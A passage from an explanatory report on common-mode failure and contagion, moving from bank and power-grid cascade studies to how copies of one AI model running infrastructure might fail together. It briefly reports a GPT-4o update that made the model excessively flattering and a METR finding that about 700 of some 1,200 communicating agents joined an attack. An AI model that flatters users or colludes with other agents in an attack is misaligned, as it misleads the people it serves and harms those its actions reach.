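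*How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (2013) reports stress tests of the Austrian banking system in which neither losses on interbank loans nor the withdrawal of short-term funding caused much contagion by itself. But when banks had also invested part of their assets in a common asset and its price fell, losses on interbank loans greatly increased the number of bankruptcies. Testing contagion alone would have missed this effect, just as a single-seed test at R = 0.8 gives no cause for alarm.

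### Why total losses cannot settle the question

The bank researchers could separate the mechanisms because they knew who had lent to whom and could switch each mechanism off in the model. Without such detail, the same loss fits many explanations. Suppose that all an investigator knows is that 55% of the nodes failed. The equation for a seeded share then has two unknowns, g and R, and for every g up to 55% there is an R that fits:

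| Share stopped directly | R | Loss if the operator had halved the share stopped directly | Loss if the operator had halved R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | 27.5% | 55% |
| 30% | 0.80 | 36.7% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 1.26 | 48.3% | 21.3% |
| 1% | 1.43 | 54.3% | 3.3% |

The four explanations imply very different remedies. In the first row, only reducing reliance on the shared model would have helped. In the last row, halving the contacts between agents would have prevented nearly the whole loss, but halving reliance on the model would have prevented almost none of it.

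A long record of ordinary years in which lone failures stayed small is evidence against the last two rows, because lone failures would sometimes grow into large outbreaks if R were well above 1. But the record has to cover the same kind of failure, so thousands of harmless crashes are poor evidence about how a malicious message would spread.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that aggregate data can't separate a hidden common factor from contagion without strong assumptions. They add a third mechanism that looks the same in such data, in which agents defer more to their peers under stress. In their example, the agents share no model, but each passes on 10% of its peers' average harm in normal periods and 60% under stress. Stress occurs in 3% of periods and raises the average harm from 0.167 to 0.375. An observer who saw only the totals might infer a shared flaw, although replacing the models would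 change nothing. Nagaraj and Lee call the mechanism a conjecture and say that no experiment has tested it.

More detailed records could help distinguish a shared cause from contagion. Simultaneous failures in agents that never exchange messages suggest a shared cause, while failures that follow message links one after another suggest contagion. Timing alone can mislead, because a vendor may release a faulty update in waves and contagion between computers may take only seconds. Nagaraj and Lee recommend varying who can contact whom in ways unrelated to the failures. For example, an operator could restrict contact at randomly chosen sites and compare how far later incidents spread at those sites and at the others.

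## Partly correlated first failures in simulated power grids

A storm makes neighbouring power lines more likely to fail on the same day, but it rarely brings down every line in its path, so the failures are partly correlated. Researchers have studied such failures with flow models, which recalculate the power on each line after every outage, remove overloaded lines and cut off customers until supply and demand balance.

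Clarfeld and colleagues used such a model to measure how much partial correlation adds to the risk of blackouts. Their first test case represents the Polish grid at its winter peak, with 2,383 buses (the junctions where lines meet) and 2,896 branches (lines and transformers). The second is a synthetic grid covering the western United States, with 10,000 buses and 12,706 branches.

Operators run grids so that no single outage starts a cascade. Clarfeld and colleagues therefore looked for pairs and triples of branches that cause a blackout when they all go out together, but not when only some of them do. They counted a cascade as a blackout if the grid lost at least 5% of its total load. The risk from each set is the probability that all its branches are out, multiplied by the load lost, and the grid's risk is the sum of these risks.

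Only 540 of the Polish grid's 4.2 million pairs of branches cause a blackout when they fail together, and only 564 of the western grid's 80.7 million do. There are too many triples to test one by one, so Clarfeld and colleagues started from large random sets of outages that caused a blackout and removed outages at random as long as the rest still caused one. From the triples they found this way, they estimated that about 64,000 triples are dangerous in the Polish grid and between 200,000 and 290,000 in the western one.

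### Linking failures with a copula

A copula is a function that combines the failure probabilities of single components into the probability that they fail together. Modellers can use it to change how strongly failures are linked without changing any component's own failure probability.

To build the Gaussian copula, which Clarfeld and colleagues chose, imagine that each branch has a hidden safety margin that varies along a bell curve. The branch goes out when its margin drops below a limit z, placed so that this happens with the right probability Q. If the margins vary independently, so do the outages. If the margins are correlated, low values tend to coincide, and two branches are out together with probability

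F₂(z₁, z₂; r),

where F₂ is the probability that two bell-curve variables with correlation r both fall below their limits.

Clarfeld and colleagues assumed that every branch is out for 0.9158 hours a year, so Q is about 0.0105%. The formula then gives these results for a pair:

| Correlation r between the margins | How often both are out, compared with independence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 times |
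| 0.10 | 4.2 times |
| 0.15 | 7.8 times |

Even in the last row, the correlation is fairly weak. If one branch is out, the chance that the other is out too rises from about 0.01% to 0.08%.

The correlation between two branches falls with the distance x between them:

r = r₀e^(−x/L).

Here r₀ is the correlation at zero distance, and L is the distance at which it drops to about 37% of r₀. Clarfeld and colleagues tried r₀ up to 0.15 and L up to 300 km. They didn't fit either number to outage records, and they had to invent the map of the Polish grid because the real locations aren't public.

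### How much the risk grows

Dividing their risk estimates by those for independent outages gives:

| r₀ | Polish grid, L = 100 km | Polish grid, L = 300 km | Western grid, L = 100 km | Western grid, L = 300 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.5–2.6 |
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 2.5–2.6 | 4.3–4.6 |

The paper describes the extremes for the Polish grid as increases of 149% and 582%, but these are ratios, so the actual increases are 49% and 482%. The results for the western grid are ranges because the number of dangerous triples is uncertain.

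Nearly all of the growth comes from blackouts starting more often. Half the dangerous pairs in the Polish grid are less than about 76 km apart. With r₀ = 0.15 and L = 300 km, two branches at that distance have a correlation of 0.116 and go out together 5.2 times as often as independent branches would, which is close to the overall ratio of 5.8. The western grid's dangerous pairs are farther apart, with a median of 169 km, so correlation that fades with distance affects them less.

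When outages are independent, triples account for less than 1% of the risk in the Polish grid. The grid has about 120 times as many dangerous triples as pairs, but each triple is nearly 10,000 times less likely to occur. At the strongest correlation, triples account for around 9% of the risk, which means the risk from them has grown more than fiftyfold. In the western grid, their share rises from 3–5% to 16–24%. Clarfeld and colleagues expect sets of four or more branches to become more important in the same way, so their totals, which stop at triples, probably understate the effect of correlation.

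*The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management*, a 2026 review, still cites Clarfeld and colleagues for the point that correlated first outages change blackout risk even when the network stays the same. The exact ratios depend on a simulator that omits some ways grids fail. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) attributes the 2025 Iberian blackout mainly to unstable voltage, which line-overload models do not represent.

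### Correlation in outage records and storms

Outage records show that transmission lines go out together far more often than they would by chance. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, grouped connected lines that went out in the same minute. They used 19 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration in the north-western United States and 12 years from New York. In both grids, 93% of the groups contained a single line and 7% contained two or more. The Bonneville grid had about 623 groups a year, so if outages happened independently at random times, only about 0.1% of them would coincide with another. The difference arises partly because protection equipment may disconnect several lines to isolate one fault.

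Larger groups were rare, but not as rare as a bell curve would suggest. In the curve that Dobson and colleagues fitted, a group with twice as many lines is about 6% as likely. Extending the curve far beyond the data gives an outage of 100 or more lines in the same minute about once in 8,000 years. A faulty update could stop hundreds of substations through a mechanism unlike the lightning strikes and equipment faults in the records, so that figure can't be used to estimate the risk from one.

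Storm models represent the shared cause of failures directly. *Spatially Dependent Sampling of Component Failures for Power System Preventive Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates Hurricane Harvey crossing a synthetic Texas grid with 2,749 lines. Forecasters do not know the storm's exact path or strength, and an error in either changes the wind in many places at once. The simulation draws these errors jointly for all lines, then lets each line fail with a probability that depends on its local wind. The paper compares 10,000 such scenarios with 10,000 in which lines fail independently. Each line's failure probability and the average number of failed lines were nearly the same in both sets, but the correlated set contained more scenarios with very many failures.

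They also tested which scenarios help an operator prepare. Generator schedules based on the ten worst correlated scenarios performed well in severe storms, while those based on the ten worst independent scenarios performed poorly. The schedules based on the worst correlated scenarios cost more in milder storms, and their average cost was 18% higher than with an ordinary 10% reserve. Planning for ten random correlated scenarios instead lowered average costs by 8% relative to that reserve. The comparison assumes that real failures are correlated, so it measures the harm from ignoring correlation but doesn't show that correlation exists.

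### Correlation by software instead of distance

Copies of an AI model share flaws wherever they run, so failures of two controllers at opposite ends of a country may be more strongly correlated than failures of two neighbouring controllers from different vendors. The copula can represent this because it accepts any consistent set of correlations. Clarfeld and colleagues mention component age as a cause of correlation unrelated to location. A modeller could set r to 0.15 for each pair of branches whose controllers run the same AI model and to 0 for all other pairs.

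If one model controls 40% of the Polish grid's branches, chosen at random, it controls both members of a dangerous pair in 16% of cases. The risk from pairs is then about 2.1 times what it would be if failures were independent. If the model controlled every branch, the risk would be 7.8 times the independent level. But the 540 dangerous pairs involve at most 1,080 branches, so at least 63% of the branches belong to none of them. An operator could therefore install the model on 40% of the branches without including both members of any dangerous pair, and correlation would then add nothing to the risk from pairs.

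This precaution works only while few copies fail at a time. The search for dangerous sets in the Polish grid began with 80 random branches, or 2.8% of the total, because trying a few random sets of that size is usually enough to find one that causes a blackout. A faulty update that stopped every copy would disable more than a thousand branches, while the risk estimate covers only pairs and triples. The grid also appears much more fragile than the base case, which tolerates 38.6% initial damage, although losing 5% of the load is much milder than a complete collapse.

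The Gaussian copula may be a poor choice for copies of one model, because it makes very large joint failures extremely rare. In the earlier beta-factor example, each of 400 pairs of stations fails with probability 1% a year, and a shared event stops all 400 once in a thousand years. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.45 gives any two pairs the same chance of failing together, but more than about 37% of the pairs fail in only one year in a thousand. The base case collapses if 386 pairs fail, which would happen less than once in ten million years under this copula. A modeller who had matched the copula perfectly to data on two copies at a time would therefore miss the collapse almost entirely. Clarfeld and colleagues allow for other copulas, but choosing among them requires data on how many copies fail at once.

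### Groups of lines that fail in the same cascades

Correlation also arises during a cascade, after the first failures. According to *Interaction Graphs for Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Grids* (Nakarmi, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, 2019), one line's failure may overload another far away, so a map of the physical grid is a poor guide to which lines fail together.

Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades*, looked for such groups in simulations of the Texas grid. They used 24 snapshots of the grid, taken at high and low demand in each season of three years. For each snapshot, they simulated 5,000 cascades by removing randomly chosen lines. They measured a cascade's size by counting only the lines that failed after the initial removal.

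If lines failed independently during a cascade, each line's own failure probability would be enough to predict how much cascade sizes vary. The actual variance was larger in every snapshot, by 18% in the mildest case and almost fortyfold in the most extreme. Yang and colleagues explain the excess by co-susceptibility, the tendency of a group of lines to fail in the same cascades. For a group of m lines, they measure it by

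γ = (n − n₀)/(m − n₀),

where n is the average number of lines in the group that fail when at least one does, and n₀ is what that average would be under independence. The measure is 0 for independent lines and 1 if the whole group fails whenever any member does. Suppose that ten lines each fail in 2% of cascades. Under independence, n₀ is about 1.1. If six of them fail on average when any does, γ is 0.55. A group counts as co-susceptible if n exceeds n₀ by more than one standard deviation of the number expected under independence.

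Checking every possible group would take too long, so Yang and colleagues linked any two lines whose failures had a correlation above 0.4. They then divided the lines into sets in which every line was linked to every other, and merged sets that had at least 80% of the possible links between them. This gave 171 groups of three or more lines, all of which met the definition. The groups were generally larger when demand was high.

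They then generated artificial cascades from only the lines' failure probabilities and the correlations within groups, using the same method of correlated bell curves with limits. In 21 of the 24 snapshots, a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting cascade sizes from those of the full simulation. The three exceptions all had high demand, and Yang and colleagues suspect that correlations among more than two lines were responsible. Because the method takes its probabilities and correlations from the simulated cascades, it summarises them well but doesn't explain why the groups exist, which the paper leaves open.

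A co-susceptible group may look like a set of AI copies in an incident record, but its members fail because of one another's overloads. The measure can also overlook a shared cause. In the earlier example, which combines lone failures with a non-lethal shock and a lethal shock, an average of 4.6 of the 400 exposed pairs fail in a year with any failure, compared with 4.1 if failures were independent. The difference is well below the standard deviation of 1.9, so the group would not count as co-susceptible, even though all 400 pairs fail at once every few centuries. The search for linked lines would still find them, because the correlation between any two pairs is about 0.42.

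### When more first failures cause a smaller loss

In a flow model, unlike in the percolation models, extra initial damage can leave more of the network working. *Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* (Bernstein, Bienstock and colleagues, 2012) proves this with a ring of identical districts. Each district has a generator that produces two units of power and two towns that use one unit each. Two parallel lines run from the generator to each town, each carrying its limit of half a unit. A tie line connects each district to the next but carries nothing, because every district supplies itself.

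Suppose both lines from one generator to one of its towns fail. The generator now sends both units to its other town, which needs only one, and the surplus flows over the tie line into the next district. There it supplies the nearer town, so the local generator sends all its power to the farther town, and again one unit is left over. The surplus travels round the whole ring. The tie lines and half of the lines inside the intact districts carry twice their limit and fail. The first district loses both towns, and every other district loses one. With ten districts, 45% of demand is still met.

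Suppose that all the lines in the first district fail, along with the tie lines on either side. This set includes the two lines from before, but now the surplus cannot flow out. The other nine districts continue as usual, and the grid meets 90% of demand.

Bernstein and colleagues remark that such reversals rarely happen in practice when the failures are geographically correlated, and when they do, both events have little effect. Their evidence comes from simulated disasters that remove everything within a circle. Copies of an AI model may be scattered across a grid rather than clustered in one area, so the remark may not apply to them. An operator preparing for a faulty update should therefore also simulate cases in which only some of the copies stop.

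The first failures in these simulations were much larger than pairs and triples. Bernstein and colleagues placed circles with a radius of 50 km at 61,327 locations on a map of 18,681 real transmission lines, mostly in the western United States. In grids where each line could carry 1.2 times its normal flow, losing 400 lines at the start led to at least 2,847 failed lines after five rounds of the cascade, and losing 1,200 led to at least 4,669. The minimum multiplier fell from about 7 to 4 as the first failure grew, much as the multiplier did in the contagion model.

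The usual rule that a grid must survive any single outage made little difference to large events. In a simulated disaster around San Francisco, it raised the share of demand still met only from 30% to 33%, but in one near the border of Idaho, Montana and Wyoming, it raised that share from 39% to 99.9%.

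## How often copies of one AI model fail together

The examples so far have used invented values for the exposed share g, the hit share φ and the event probability q. AI models have not run infrastructure long enough to leave a useful failure record. The closest evidence comes from faulty software updates, faults in AI services, and tests in which many models answer the same questions. How far this evidence applies depends on the kind of shared cause.

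### Flaws that need a trigger

A latent flaw is present in every copy but does no harm until a particular input or condition triggers it. In an example from ordinary software, a flaw in CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program, crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. According to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*, the flaw involved a type of instruction that CrowdStrike had introduced in February. It had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Early files accepted any value in the last field, so testing did not reveal the mismatch. On 19 July a new file required a specific value there, which made the sensor try to read memory beyond the data it had and crashed the computers.

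An AI model's trigger might be a combination of readings that never occurred in its training data. The hit share is then the share of copies that encounter the trigger, multiplied by the share of those copies that fail as a result. Suppose a corrupted weather forecast stops 90% of the copies that receive it. About 360 of the 400 exposed pairs of stations in the earlier example stop if they all use the same forecasting service, and about 36 stop if only 40 use it.

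The copies also have to meet the trigger at about the same time. If each exposed pair meets it once a year on average, at unrelated moments, and repairs take a day, then only about one of the 400 pairs is down on a typical day. The failures then look independent, even though the copies share a flaw. A trigger such as a date, a heat wave or a common data feed would make the pairs fail at about the same time.

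*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs or scenarios. To fail together in this way, the agents must share both the weakness and the input that triggers it. An operator could therefore lower φ by giving sites different data sources, even if they all keep the same model.

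### Updates that spread before anyone stops them

A bad update can hit every copy that installs it before the vendor withdraws it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the faulty July file as a routine update meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and, according to its *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), released a corrected version 78 minutes later, at 05:27 UTC. Windows computers that came online after that were safe, and the fault did not affect Mac or Linux computers.

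How much damage 78 minutes allows depends on the speed of the rollout. Suppose that one AI model runs 80% of the pairs in the base case, and that its vendor sends out a fatal update at a steady pace and stops after 78 minutes. The results are as follows:

| Planned length of the rollout | Hit share φ | Initial damage | Share of nodes still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 minutes or less | 100% | 80% | 0% |
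| 3 hours | 43% | 34.7% | 47% |
| 6 hours | 22% | 17.3% | 74% |
| 24 hours | 5% | 4.3% | 91% |

The base case survives only if the vendor planned a rollout longer than about 2 hours and 42 minutes. However, when the update protects against an attack already under way, a slow rollout leaves the last sites vulnerable for longer. A slow rollout also helps only if the fault appears quickly. A rollout lasting a few days would not have exposed CrowdStrike's February mismatch, which caused no failure until the July file triggered it.

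Adding more monitors may not speed up detection much either. Nagaraj and Lee show that if N monitors have errors of the same size and a correlation of r between any two, the variance of their average is

σ²(r + (1 − r)/N),

where σ² is the variance of one monitor's error. With r = 0.5, ten monitors reduce the variance to 55% of a single monitor's, but a thousand can't bring it below 50%. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four and adds essentially nothing. A vendor who used copies of one AI model to watch a rollout could have the same problem.

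Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. If every Windows machine counts as a node, that share is the initial damage, g × φ. Calculating g and φ separately would require knowing how many machines ran the sensor. For example, φ would be 85% if 10 million machines ran it and 50% if 17 million did.

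Initial damage of 1% has little effect in the base case, which still keeps 94.5% of its nodes. Yet Microsoft describes broad economic and social effects, which it attributes to enterprises' use of CrowdStrike. The worldwide average includes home computers, few of which would have had the CrowdStrike sensor. A planner therefore needs to know the share of exposed systems among those that keep a particular region running, which could be far higher than the share among all computers.

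The time of day probably mattered too. The release came just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so an American office computer that was off overnight would not have received it. Control systems for power and water run around the clock, so an update of this kind would probably reach a larger share of them.

Withdrawing the file prevented further crashes but did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, and that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Many customers recovered within hours, but the return to normal took up to ten days. For a cascade, this recovery time matters more than the 78 minutes, because other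 systems must run without the failed nodes until someone restores them.

The event probability q depends on how often a vendor ships updates as well as on how carefully it tests them, so q can be substantial even when the failure rate per update is very small. Suppose one update in 10,000 is fatal. If the vendor ships one update a day, the chance of at least one fatal update in a year is about 3.6%. At ten updates a day, it is about 31%.

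### Faults in AI services

Two faults in AI services in 2025 made the models' answers worse without stopping the services. In one of them, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, according to Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025. The error began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. After Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

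The 16% is a share of requests, not of AI instances. If the system had routed each request independently, an instance that sent ten requests during that hour would have had an 83% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. But once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so the errors were concentrated on fewer users, who each received many of them. For a power grid, occasional poor decisions at most sites could have very different effects from constant poor decisions at one site in six.

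The fault at OpenAI came from an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and found that it made the model excessively flattering. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. The update had replaced the old version for ChatGPT's users generally, so nearly all of them were exposed. OpenAI's checks before release had not specifically measured flattery, and a vendor can miss a fault that its tests don't look for even when it releases an update in stages.

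The service kept running in both cases, so a percolation model would set the initial damage to zero. The cases are better evidence of how long a vendor may take to notice a subtle fault, a delay that ranged from days to weeks. The CrowdStrike fault, by contrast, was obvious at once because the computers crashed.

The share of AI agents that misbehave together can also be hard to interpret. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined an attack, but the agents had communicated, so this figure combines the effects of a shared cause with those of contagion between agents.

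### Hostile inputs and the choice of target

Copies of a model have identical weights (the numbers learned in training), so an input that misleads one copy is likely to mislead others with similar instructions and tools, if it reaches them. If a hostile message works on 90% of the copies that receive it but reaches only 30% of all copies, φ is 27%. A copy that reads public documents is easier to reach than one that accepts data only from its own station's sensors.

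Segments offer little protection against an attacker who can strike all of them at once, as the contagion model showed. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend giving each segment its own login credentials, identity system and supply chain, so that an attacker has to break into each one separately.

Accidents and attacks differ mainly in what determines when and where they happen. Nagaraj and Lee call an event unintentional if its trigger does not depend on how the operator has designed the system. For example, a bad update hits a widely used model because the fault happens to be in that model. Their earlier theorem about a common shock applies unchanged to such events. An attacker, by contrast, studies the design and picks the target.

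Their model of this choice gives the attacker two options. One is to attack the model that K agents share, which causes harm M per agent. This costs c_s and carries an expected penalty Π, such as retaliation. The other is to attack a separate, smaller target, which causes harm v, costs c_v and carries almost no penalty. If λ is the value the attacker places on each unit of harm, the shared model is the better target once K exceeds

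K* = (c_s + Π − c_v + λv)/(λM).

With λ = 1, M = 1, v = 5, c_s = 100, Π = 300 and c_v = 5, the threshold is 400 copies. An attacker who does not fear the penalty would prefer the shared model at 100 copies or more. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that supervisors could make a shared model less attractive to attackers by having its provider strengthen its defences or by raising the penalty.

The number of copies can also affect q. Suppose the attacker chooses q directly, and a higher probability of success requires effort that costs κq²/2. The expected gain is λMKq, so the best choice is

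q = λMK/κ,

up to a maximum of 1. If 400 copies lead to an attack probability of 1% a year, 4,000 copies lead to 10%. In an accident, more copies increase the damage but leave q unchanged.

This result assumes that the cost of attacking a model, κ, doesn't depend on its number of customers, K. But a vendor with ten times as many customers may spend much more on security. If κ rises in proportion to K, the attack probability stays constant. Whether large vendors protect their models that much better is an empirical question. Nagaraj and Lee describe the attacker's abilities and costs as the least certain inputs to their model.

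An attacker can also wait until the system is already damaged, whereas an accident would coincide with such damage only by chance. In the base case, a hostile input that stops 24% of all pairs would normally leave about 65% of the system working. If a storm has already disabled 20% of the pairs at random, only 0.8 × 0.76, or 60.8%, survive both events. This is below the 61.4% that the system needs, so it collapses.

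If the failure can spread from copy to copy, an attacker may be able to increase the branching ratio R too. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that if R is 0.8, an attacker has to make transmission on each contact 25% more likely to raise R to the threshold of 1. An operator who had measured R only in accidental failures would overestimate how far below the threshold R would stay in an attack.

The record of past attacks may be a poor guide to the worst ones. Most criminals want money and may avoid a large shared target because attacking it invites retaliation, whereas someone who wants to cause disruption may choose it for its size. If someone seeking disruption successfully attacks the shared model in one year out of a hundred, and all other attacks do less damage, then those years are the worst 1%.

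Nagaraj and Lee argue that this bias comes from attackers' incentives rather than from a small sample, so a longer record would not necessarily correct it. They recommend that supervisors test systems against imposed scenarios instead of relying only on past losses. They also find that better detection can push an attacker with a fixed amount of effort towards methods that monitors can't see. A fall in detected attacks would then be weak evidence that q had fallen.

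### How many nodes rely on the same model

Surveys of which providers firms use give a rough idea of g. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the times firms named an outside model provider. For cloud computing, which many models run on, the top three accounted for 73%. These figures count how often firms named a provider, so they don't show what share of systems would stop if one of that provider's models failed. They also cover only finance in the UK, and power or water companies may use AI quite differently.

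Counting firms can miss how much depends on each one. Nagaraj and Lee cite research by Eisenbach and colleagues on the US wholesale payment system, where banks settle large payments with one another. An attack on the five most active banks would affect about a third of the network by value. If those five used the same AI model, g would be tiny as a share of all banks but large as a share of payments.

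Operators may not know which models they rely on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes supply chains in which one company trains a model, one or more others adapt it, and the final user may not learn about risks that arose earlier. Suppose that five vendors each supply control software to 20% of a region's stations, and three of them have adapted the same underlying model. A mistake in one vendor's own software exposes 20% of the stations, while a flaw in the underlying model exposes 60%. If four of the vendors use the same cloud provider, an outage there exposes 80%. An operator that considered only the vendors named in its contracts would estimate 20% in all three cases.

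*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) includes data, software libraries, hardware and update channels in the AI supply chain. A compromise anywhere in that chain can create a common-mode risk for organisations that otherwise operate independently. The paper also describes "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or documentation. A survey that asks managers which models their organisation has bought would miss it.

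Models sold under different names can behave almost identically. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. The two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the models were directly related. The match does not prove that the models share weights, but a utility that bought one of each as a precaution against shared failures would have reason to ask whether they do.

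### Errors shared by different models

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. One data set, from the Helm leaderboard, contained answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

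Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. Each factor was associated with about seven percentage points more agreement on the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be used to tell how often two models are wrong together.

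Models' errors can also be correlated outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions about events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

This correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models have in common, because part of it comes from the outcomes, which are the same for all three models. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three forecasters who always answered 50% would be off by the same amount on every question, so their errors would have a correlation of 1, although they shared no particular flaw.

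For initial damage, the more useful measure is the all-fail rate A, the share of tasks on which every model in a pool is wrong. The correlations between pairs of models do not determine it. Suppose two pools of three models each attempt 100 tasks:

| Models that are wrong on a task | Tasks in pool X | Tasks in pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 30, or 10 for each model |
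| Exactly two | 30, or 10 for each pair | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 10 |

In both pools, each model is wrong on 20 tasks and any two models are wrong together on 10, so the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.375. But A is zero in pool X and 10% in pool Y, so an engineer can't tell which pool is safer from the error rates and pairwise correlations alone.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this problem exists for any pool of three or more models and measures A directly. All 67 models in the pool, from 21 providers, were wrong together on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. If each model had been wrong on 20% of the problems, independently of the others, the probability of all 67 being wrong on the same problem would have been about 10^(−47).

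Chen then estimated A from the correlations between every pair of models. A Gaussian copula, the kind used in the Polish grid study, predicted 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. Another copula, which makes extreme joint failures more likely, predicted only 2.6%. Chen takes the gap as a sign of a common-mode component that correlations between pairs cannot represent. This component would act like the lethal shock in the binomial failure rate model.

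The size of the gap is uncertain because the 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figure, because a wrong key makes every correct model look wrong at once. If eight of the 17 problems had such mistakes, A would fall to nine in 322, or 2.8%, close to the predictions. Chen reports no such mistakes, but found that an earlier grading program had misjudged models that gave long answers, and regraded all the answers.

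The prediction also depends on how the correlation is measured. Treating right and wrong answers as ones and zeros gives an average correlation of 0.53 and a predicted A of about 0.16%. Chen estimated the correlation between hidden abilities that vary along a bell curve, which gives 0.78 and a predicted A of 2.1% in a simpler version of the copula model. The observed rate is more than 30 times the first prediction but only about 2.5 times the second. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the first method and greatly overstated the gap.

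The all-fail rate also depends on the form of the questions. It was 7.9% on programming tasks, and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions when the models had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice questions can hide joint failures because one lucky guess keeps a question out of the count. If 67 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right.

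### The choice of baseline

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models get every question right on the easy half of a test, and each gets 40% wrong on the hard half, independently of the other. Each model is then wrong on 20% of all questions. Both are wrong on 8%, twice the 4% that a calculation ignoring difficulty would give, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

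*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises this objection to Kim and colleagues' results. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers. The 2026 analysis used the same two leaderboards, with somewhat different sets of models, and added the difficulty of each answer option to the baseline, so that the probability that a model judges an option correctly depends on both that difficulty and the model's ability. With this baseline, the excess agreement shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

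The result also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues compared only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem unusually similar. With no other models in the comparison, the method treated their shared mistakes as a sign of difficult questions. The similarity appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Similarity may therefore be hardest to detect when nearly all the models being compared are alike.

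Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data alone how much agreement is excessive, and have to justify their baseline on other grounds. The choice of baseline also affects how to interpret Chen's result, since some of the 17 problems may have been too hard for every model in the pool.

If an unusual heat wave leads every model to make a fatal mistake, the initial damage is the same whether the models share a flaw or the situation is inherently hard, because the same stations stop. The cause matters for prevention, though. Using a different model could help if some models lack the flaw, but if every available model fails in the situation, the stations need another kind of safeguard, such as an operator who can take over.

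### From wrong answers to outages

Even a well-measured A is weak evidence about how many stations would stop at once. A model that gives a wrong answer keeps running, and many wrong answers do no harm. Test designers choose questions hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, whereas a controller at a pumping station makes mostly routine decisions. An A of 5.2% on competition mathematics therefore does not mean that 5.2% of those decisions would go wrong at every station.

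Tests also give every model the same question, so they leave out one of the main uncertainties about φ. In a real network, a local sensor fault may give only one station a difficult input. Stations might also all make the same mistake months apart. A is a share of tasks, while q is a probability per period, so converting one into the other requires knowing how often a dangerous input reaches many sites at once.

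In other respects, the tests may understate the danger because they compare different models. Copies of one model should resemble each other at least as closely when they receive the same input. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who found that the programs one model wrote were less varied than those in its training data. Changing the prompts or the randomness settings did not solve the problem. Giving each copy slightly different instructions may therefore not make their failures independent.

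Question-and-answer tests also miss faults in delivery. Testing how well the Falcon sensor recognised threats would not have revealed that a mismatch in the number of fields could crash the computer. Trials would give more direct evidence about φ if they sent the same faulty update or data feed to copies at many sites, in simulation or on spare equipment, and recorded how many stopped and how long they took to recover.

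## How many different models would be enough

An operator who worries that all copies of one AI model will fail together can buy several models, so that a fault in one leaves the others running. The number needed depends on how the stations support each other, how evenly the models share the work, and whether different models fail separately.

### Routes that avoid each model

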